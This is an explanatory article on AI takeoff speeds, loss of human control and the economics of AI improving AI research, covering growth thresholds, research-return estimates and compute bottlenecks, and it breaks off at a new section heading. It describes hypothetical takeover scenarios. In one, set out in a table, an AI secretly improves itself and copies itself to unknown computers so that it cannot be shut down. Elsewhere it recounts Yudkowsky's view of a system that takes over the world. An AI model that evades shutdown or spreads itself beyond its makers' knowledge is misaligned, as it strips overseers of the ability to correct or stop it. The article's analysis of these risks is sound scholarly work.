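# Automation of the economy and software: rapid loss of control or gradual transition?

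## What fast takeoff, gradual transition and loss of control mean

Companies are handing a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), from writing software and answering customers to parts of the research that produces the next AI systems. Much of this work runs on connected software, so one system's output becomes another's input. Researchers disagree about how quickly the change will come and whether people can steer it. Some expect AI to advance so quickly that within months no institution could check it. Others expect decades of adoption and adjustment, as with electricity. A third group also expects slow change but thinks people will gradually lose control anyway.

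Takeoff is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from modest economic importance to doing most work better than people. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, or is one in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has ever doubled in four. A gradual transition takes years or decades and has visible intermediate stages. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer notice, correct or stop what automated systems do on important matters. How fast the change comes and whether people can still correct it are separate questions, although much of the older writing treats them as one.

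### Origins of the dispute

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the explosion would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity" for such an event, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. He also quoted Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

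In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the exchange as an e-book, together with a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. Haggstrom (2013) summarised the two positions. Yudkowsky gave weight to a spiral in which an AI builds a smarter AI, and so on, until one system can take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected people to learn to emulate human brains in software, after which cheap copies of minds would quickly transform the labour market and the economy.

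Hanson also thought change could be fast. A decade earlier, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The economy of the 1990s doubled every 15 years. If history was a guide, Hanson wrote, it might pass within about fifty years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. He differed from Yudkowsky mostly in expecting the growth to happen throughout an economy rather than inside one project that leaves everyone else behind.

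The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he was a gradualist only by comparison, since he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions of a thing are easier to make, and that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. He concluded that economic growth should climb through intermediate levels, such as 50% a year before 100%, and guessed that years would separate the two.

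Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted the first premise in a sense and rejected the second. He argued that the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical precursor an hour earlier, which was of no use to anyone, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He also argued that a modestly capable AI would not show up in growth figures, because regulators and institutions already limit the pace of growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, saves little when approval takes most of the time. Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee comparison in his essay. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies do select AI systems for it, so the useful intermediate versions that evolution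 skipped should appear this time. Yudkowsky thought this did not settle the matter, because a small genetic change had opened up a huge range of new abilities at once, and AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

The disagreement comes down to the shape of the curve relating how good an AI is to how much it changes the world. Neither man had measurements of it. The chimpanzee case is a single data point from evolution, a process unlike engineering. Christiano expected smoothness because technologies have usually developed that way, though he conceded that nuclear weapons were an exception.

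During the 2020s, the discussion widened from a single machine to an economy run by many. Language models became the basis for AI agents, which use their own tools and accounts to carry out tasks with many steps, and companies put these agents to work alongside one another. In such an economy, developers might control each system without anyone controlling what the systems do together. In an early example of agents interacting at scale, a social network called Moltbook drew public attention in January 2026 because more than a million AI agents populated it. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that security researchers then found that people were directing most of the activity.

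### Takeoff measured by economic growth

Christiano's essay also gave the most widely used test for a slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same pattern should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3%, which is roughly the present pace, it doubles in about 23 years. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast put world growth in 2026 at 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). To double in four years, an economy must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one year, it must grow by 100%.

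In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2003) gives estimates of average output growth by period over two thousand years. The table shows some of these rates as doubling times, beside the two thresholds in Christiano's test.

| Economy and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 217 years |
| World, 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years |
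| World, 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 years |
| World, 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 14.5 years |
| World, 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 23 years |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9.29% | 7.8 years |
| Threshold for a slow takeoff | 19% | 4 years |
| Threshold for a fast takeoff | 100% | 1 year |

A "slow" takeoff would be nearly four times as fast as the postwar boom, the fastest period that Maddison records for the world as a whole. It would be twice as fast as Japan's boom, the highest rate for any country or region in Maddison's table, and Japan was catching up with richer countries. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that even 7% a year, enough to double an economy in a decade, has been sustained only by a few countries that were catching up, and that the same rate in the richest economies would be new. Ten years at the slow-takeoff threshold would make the world economy between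 five and six times as large, compared with a third larger after ten years at 3%.

Growth in a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any before it, but it would speed up in a way that has many precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output back to prehistory for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The earlier one is less certain because the records are so sparse. The industrial revolution does not qualify, because growth sped up gradually enough to avoid this. These findings support a presumption of gradual change, but only weakly, because the two exceptions coincide with the deepest change in how people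 lived, and a forecaster who expects AI to matter as much as farming did can cite them as precedents.

Writers also use the word "slow" differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so he would call most of Christiano's slow takeoffs moderate. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as an AI's rise in power over minutes, days or months "without human control". This definition makes loss of control part of a fast takeoff, but whether a fast takeoff could stay under control ought to be an open question.

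A harder objection is that output may be the wrong thing to measure. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. On that view, there would never be a year of 30% growth. The growth figures for 2026 cannot show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right, because both expect ordinary growth while AI remains below some threshold.

The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that smooth technical progress can also fail Christiano's test. Suppose that AI-driven activity makes up 0.01% of world output and grows steadily, tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them. After three years, world output has risen by only 19%, and AI accounts for less than a tenth of it. Within weeks, a twelve-month period begins in which the whole economy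 doubles, and no four-year doubling has come before it. By the economic definition this is a fast takeoff, although anyone tracking the AI sector would have seen it coming from the start.

### Takeoff measured by what AI can do

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a different measure in the *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023. It is the time from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when AI could readily perform all of them as well as a human professional. The measure doesn't depend on whether anyone has put the AI to use, or on whether one system or many working together do the tasks.

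The length of a takeoff then depends on how much harder it is to automate all tasks than the first fifth of them, and on how fast effective compute grows after that first fifth. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much of it as the first fifth does. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period and thought a hundredfold possible, since investors would spend more and AI would already be speeding up AI research. A 10,000-fold increase takes just under six years at fivefold growth a year and two years at a hundredfold.

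In 2023, Davidson used this model, and doubts about it, to estimate how long a takeoff would last, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. He gave a 10% chance of under three months, 25% of under a year, 50% of under three years and 80% of under ten. He described these odds as in flux and not robust, and they assumed that training such an AI would take an enormous amount of computing power. With a requirement 100,000 times smaller, his odds rose to 40% for under a year and 70% for under three years. Sarma and colleagues report that progress has since been faster than assumed in the earlier forecasting model on which Davidson built. In his framework, that points towards shorter takeoffs than his 2023 odds suggest.

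The model does not require a sudden leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A three-year takeoff would count as a gradual transition, with stages that people could observe as they happened, but it would be shorter than a single term of many governments.

### Three speeds

Davidson's yardstick tracks how fast capabilities improve, which can be quite different from how fast they come into use, known as diffusion. Davidson guessed that AI able to do everything would arrive about three years after AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks, but that deployment would take about ten years to go from a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them. That estimate assumed aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its developers or users intend. Deployment would be slower because workers would resist, organisations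 would need to change their routines, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. They also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a service is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Expert forecasts also show a gap between capability and use. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year difference reflects the lag between capability and use, and part probably reflects the wording of the questions. An engineer who predicts human-level AI by 2030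 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

Human influence can also decline quickly or slowly, but the speed of that decline has no agreed unit comparable to GDP growth. One could measure the share of important decisions that people can still overturn, or how long an organisation would need to run without its automated systems before its staff could do the work again. Influence does not necessarily fall at the same rate as the use of automation rises. A bank might automate all its lending but keep enough trained staff to check and reverse any decision, so human influence would not fall. A grid operator might automate a single function, dismiss the only engineers who understood it and then be unable to take the function back. That change would barely show up in economic statistics.

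Alignment affects how the three speeds relate. As long as AI systems do what people want, people's decisions about deployment slow AI's effects, which then lag behind its capabilities. Davidson expected that the influence of misaligned systems could instead jump as soon as they could override those decisions. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people notice only the third speed, by which time it is too late.

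### What counts as loss of control

Control, as defined at the outset, requires several abilities. To notice a problem, people need information that they can understand in time to act on it. To correct it, they need the access, skills and legal authority to change what the system does. To stop it, they need to be able to switch the system off and live with the consequences. If a government has the legal power to shut down an automated payment network, but doing so would stop food deliveries the next morning, it has lost control of the network because it could use that power only by causing ruinous harm.

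An accident falls short of loss of control. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the harm may be grave, but investigators can find the cause and the manufacturer can withdraw the model. A stock market or computer network crash comes closer, because for some minutes events may move faster than anyone can follow. If an exchange can halt trading, cancel the faulty orders and reopen the next day, people have lost control only briefly. A crash turns into lasting loss of control if recovery fails, or if crashes become so frequent that there isn't time to repair the damage between them. Ordinary disruption may close a whole line of work and leave many people poorer, but it isn't loss of control as long as voters and companies can still change course, even if they choose not to.

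The definition also doesn't require a hostile or disobedient AI, or a catastrophe, though people often associate both with the term. Each system might do what its owner asks while no one controls the combined result. People could also lose control of systems that continue to treat them well, and would then depend on that treatment continuing.

Control comes in degrees, and people can lose it in one sector while keeping it in another. They may also have trouble telling whether they still have it, because they only find out whether they can intervene when someone tries to.

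### Four combinations

Since speed and control are separate questions, there are four possible answers to the pair of them.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | AI automates its own development within a few months. The developer and its government approve each step, and halt the process twice to investigate odd behaviour. | An AI improves itself in secret over several weeks, copies itself to computers that its makers do not know about and can no longer be shut down. |
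| **Gradual transition** | AI spreads through hospitals, factories and offices over thirty years, while courts, insurers and regulators adjust the rules after each failure. | Over the same thirty years companies and ministries hand over one decision after another, until no one is left who could check the systems or run things without them. |

All four are coherent, and the dispute is over how likely each one is. Yudkowsky assigns nearly all the probability to the upper right cell. Among the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues survey, the scenario *AI 2027* describes rapid gains driven by automated AI research, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions and organisations to slow AI's spread however capable it becomes. People who agree about speed can still disagree about control, which is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row.

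The rows and columns are linked, because a slower change leaves more time to find and repair mistakes. How much this improves safety depends on how people use the time, and the companies best placed to use it may also have the most to gain from pressing ahead. The top row depends more narrowly on whether AI that improves AI can keep accelerating without a growing supply of researchers and chips from outside.

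## Self-sustaining acceleration: when AI that improves AI keeps speeding up

Good's 1965 argument goes directly from a machine that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion, which assumes that the feedback loop is strong enough to run away. Feedback loops, in which a system's output contributes to its own further growth or failure, are common in technology, and most never run away. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into better computers, yet the industry has needed ever more engineers to keep up its pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement, and argue that AI could take over all of AI research without setting off an explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find or some other input ran short.

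Whether progress speeds up depends on how strong the loop is. Economists measure this strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If a 1% improvement in AI software raises its rate of improvement by more than 1%, progress gets faster with every gain. If the rate rises by less than 1%, each gain leads to a smaller percentage gain than the one before, and progress slows even though the loop is still running.

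Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed. Here, an intelligence explosion means an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because it could take decades to become dramatic. Most recent studies hold the stock of chips fixed and examine software alone, because a better program can be used the day it is finished, while a chip factory takes years to build. Feedback loops that run through investment and economic output are slower.

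### The research-growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how later writers adapted it to AI. The model starts from one equation:

improvement per year = constant × labour^λ × efficiency^(1−β)

Efficiency here means how much work of a given quality AI software can do with a fixed amount of computing power, or compute. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. But λ should be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. At 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by about half. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easier discoveries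 are made. If β were zero, the same staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At 0.4, once efficiency has doubled, the same staff can raise it at only about three-quarters of the earlier percentage rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, then, progress fades. AI changes this once it can do research as well as people can. From that point, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Putting efficiency in the place of labour gives:

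improvement per year = constant × efficiency^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by efficiency gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to efficiency^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so progress accelerates.

Small differences add up over many doublings. In each case in the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and the exponents are invented.

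| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.87 times as long | equally long | 1.15 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | just under 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |

The doubling times in the first column shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them would add up to less than four years. Mathematicians call the point at which a quantity grows without limit by a finite date a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one. The curve could still describe events well for a long time before some limit intervenes.

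The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Ord writes *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while most other writers use *r* for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. For the first column of the table, Ord's number is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, so they put a case on the same side of the threshold but at different distances from it. From here on, *r* means the ratio, which is also the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their cumulative research effort.

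Crossing the threshold also matters less in the short run than this suggests, because full automation would bring a large one-off jump in research labour whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of that jump from tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens for what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of ten times in either direction.

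In the fading case from the table, where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour immediately makes progress about sixteen times as fast. Progress then slows gradually, falling to a tenth of its peak pace only after efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. If nothing else got in the way, people living through this would see something very like an explosion, even though it mathematically counts as fizzling out.

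The equation also leaves out improvements in AI researchers' ability. Efficiency determines only how many of them there are, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. Nobody has a good account of how much a cleverer researcher is worth compared with more researchers of the same ability.

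### Why the length of each step matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. They train a model, the model helps them build its successor, and the successor can't help with the next model until it has been built itself. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

This changes the conditions for a singularity. If every trip takes three months, only a finite number can fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur however much each trip adds. Ord proves that a singularity needs two things. Generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, and the gains, which may each be tiny, must add up to an infinite one. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, because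 they add up to 2. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they add up to an unlimited amount of time, so they rule out a singularity even if the gains on each trip are spectacular.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a neat example in 1985, in which AIs do all the work of making computers faster and run on those computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The total time approaches four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

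The outcome changes if each doubling must take at least three months. That is optimistic for building new chips, but Chan and colleagues report that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so after 45 months computers are sixteen times as fast with or without the minimum. In the next three months, computers double in speed infinitely many times in Solomonoff's original version, but only once with the minimum. From then on, they get sixteen times faster every year, which is extraordinary but steady growth that never becomes infinite.

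Ord thinks some kind of floor is particularly likely. The loops in AI development run at very different speeds. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools) within seconds. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to put into effect, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slow ones also make progress.

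Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through phases. Growth would start at the percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. The rate would climb as AI takes over and generation times fall, then level off much higher once they can fall no further. Finally, growth would slow as the technology nears some ceiling. During the climb, growth would be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. A rising growth rate of this kind implies a singularity under the standard equation, but not when the steps have a fixed length.

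With this correction, the forecast no longer reaches infinity, but much of the danger remains. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The generation time does limit the number of natural stopping points. A company with a three-month loop has four new models a year to inspect before it lets them work on the next, but the theorem doesn't limit how much better each model can be than the last. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

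He also concludes that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole course of the process, so we cannot tell from a measurement of one period. An elasticity above 1 today is only modest evidence for an explosion.

### Ideas getting harder to find

The most direct test of the standard model is to estimate *r* from historical data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill then examined how reliable the evidence was in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They estimated research effort from the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding success. They compared the growth in research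 effort with the growth in software efficiency, which is how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older one.

Their central estimates of *r* in the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which all imply acceleration. Chan and colleagues quote 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for these estimates. Only the last interval, for language models, excludes values at which the loop would fade.

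Averaging over the three fields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This assumes full automation and no other bottleneck, meaning a necessary input or task that cannot be sped up and so limits overall progress.

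The λ of 1.40 in that calculation is doubtful, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Each researcher would have to become more productive as the field grew, despite more duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such exponents are unrealistic. They have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between the exponents as well as on their ratio. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same *r* lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the qualitative result holds but the timing is uncertain.

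Flaws in the measurements behind *r* could make the estimates too low or too high. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network that came from work on computer vision. If the omitted fields grew more slowly, total research effort grew more slowly than the paper count suggests, and the true *r* is higher. But the estimates also come from years when AI companies were rapidly buying chips. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

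Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of effort, combining OpenAI's staff and its compute after late 2022. Staff grew by 0.85 a year on a logarithmic scale and compute by 1.3, and they gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Total research input therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew by about 1.1. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth gives an *r* of roughly 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. That estimate is useful because chess programs have numerical ratings, which give researchers a much better record of progress than they have in other fields.

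### Tasks only people can do

All these estimates assume full automation. Until it arrives, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much it can accelerate research. Suppose that coding is half of a laboratory's work and that AI makes coding eight times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours for everything else and a little over 6 for the code, so the laboratory completes about 1.8 times as many projects. If coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, and output would only double.

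Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science in general. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *S*, the whole goes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times as fast, and even an infinitely capable AI cannot make it more than 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, since the mix of bottlenecks may itself change. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* builds a fuller model on the same idea, in which the effect of AI depends on its share of the tasks, its productivity at them and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

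The limit rises as the share of automated work grows. When AI does 90% of the work, the limit is ten times the original speed, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Forecasters who use this arithmetic to argue that AI research cannot explode assume that the share not yet automated stays fixed. Acceleration depends on how quickly that share shrinks, which is where Tadepalli's October 2026 paper starts.

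Tadepalli, an economist, objects that the standard equation counts labour as a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could match any brilliant researcher, and enough copies of a weak AI could match a strong one. His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the pace of research is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability grows, a fixed stock of chips supplies the same number of AI workers for more and more tasks. AI research never becomes fully automatic in this model, but it can still accelerate without limit if the human share of tasks shrinks quickly enough.

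He then estimated a version of *r* for each kind of progress. He measured capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete, and assumed that research work follows a regular pattern from short tasks to long ones. On his baseline figures, each doubling of that task length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

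In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both kinds of progress were above the threshold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The comparison between the two kinds of progress is firmer, because the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. People worried or hopeful about an explosion tend to watch for new AI capabilities. His results suggest that they should also watch how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed standard of work, since that rate alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

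The model may understate what an AI with much better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue could do, because the model counts such an AI only as an efficient worker. However, it may also overstate progress, because it includes chips for running AI researchers but none for testing their ideas.

### Experiments need chips

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, and tests use compute. If research needs experiments and thought in roughly fixed proportions, adding more AI thought without adding chips would soon stop speeding up research. This compute objection is the most serious challenge to a software-only explosion.

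Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the threshold depends on whether compute and labour can replace each other. If they are good substitutes, the familiar condition applies, and λ must be greater than β. In an intermediate case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, a shortage of compute slows research without stopping it, and only labour's part of λ counts. If compute and labour are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, acceleration requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research goes on. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

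The intermediate case overturns the optimistic estimates of *r*. Ho and Whitfill put the contribution of compute to research at about two-thirds, based on how OpenAI splits its research budget between chips and staff. If compute is held fixed, only one-third of the returns remain, so central values of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6. The same data thus support a self-sustaining acceleration or rule it out, depending on an assumption about compute that no one has properly tested.

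Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the companies changed their mix of chips and people as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they used raw compute as the measure, they found a strong shift towards chips and an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that chips and people are substitutes. They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments that a company could run near the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. This time the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

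Two defensible readings of the same records therefore give opposite answers, and the records are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, it would not matter much, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

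Whether the acceleration sustains itself then depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this helps only if useful experiments stay the same size. If they must grow with the largest models, better software lets a company train a larger model, and the necessary experiments grow by the same proportion.

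Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues makes the first possibility look less promising. According to Tadepalli, they retrained old kinds of language model with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the scale of leading systems. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help larger models more. Changes that help equally at any scale gave about a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, or 0.09 a year on the logarithmic scale. Tadepalli pools this figure with three much higher estimates to get a baseline of 0.92. If the low figure alone were right, his efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report a smaller contrast from the same line of work, with gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In both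 cases, much of the gain that appears to come from better algorithms seems to have depended on a growing supply of chips.

However, a shortage of compute may not limit software progress until that progress is already very fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which compute and labour are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. Progress could not accelerate forever, but a laboratory that reached this limit would make a year's progress in about twelve days.

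### Data, long training runs and research that resists division

AI progress also needs data, which software alone may not supply. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that from about 2028 the stock of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having a model generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. The method suits AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, however, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore take seriously the possibility of a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising AI software but improves little at work that is hard to check.

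They also expect temporary growth spurts. If the cost of training consists of two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them, progress on that part may accelerate for a while, but eliminating it entirely would only halve the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, so a laboratory might see a year of rapid progress and then very little.

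Long training runs also limit the pace, because they set a minimum for Ord's generation time. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently so that a model reaches the same standard sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

More chips cannot always shorten a training run, because many of its calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extends this into a general objection to the standard equation, which implies that for any fixed λ, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to test each change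 before they know what to change next. Trammell argues that at any moment, only a limited number of researchers can usefully divide up work and combine their results, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem.

The consequences depend on how quickly methods for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. AI researchers have an advantage because a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew, without years of education. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI replaces people, which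 would raise the maximum but not remove it.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the feedback loop below the threshold but strengthening. Several of the missing numbers are in company accounts. They found no figures, for example, on what share of their research budgets laboratories spend on running AI researchers. Other questions require experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. Trammell suggests having larger and larger teams of AI agents try to speed up the training of one small model, to see when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work. Both experiments could begin on modest hardware, but checking whether the discoveries still work in the largest models would take a training run of that size, which only a handful of companies can afford.

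## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

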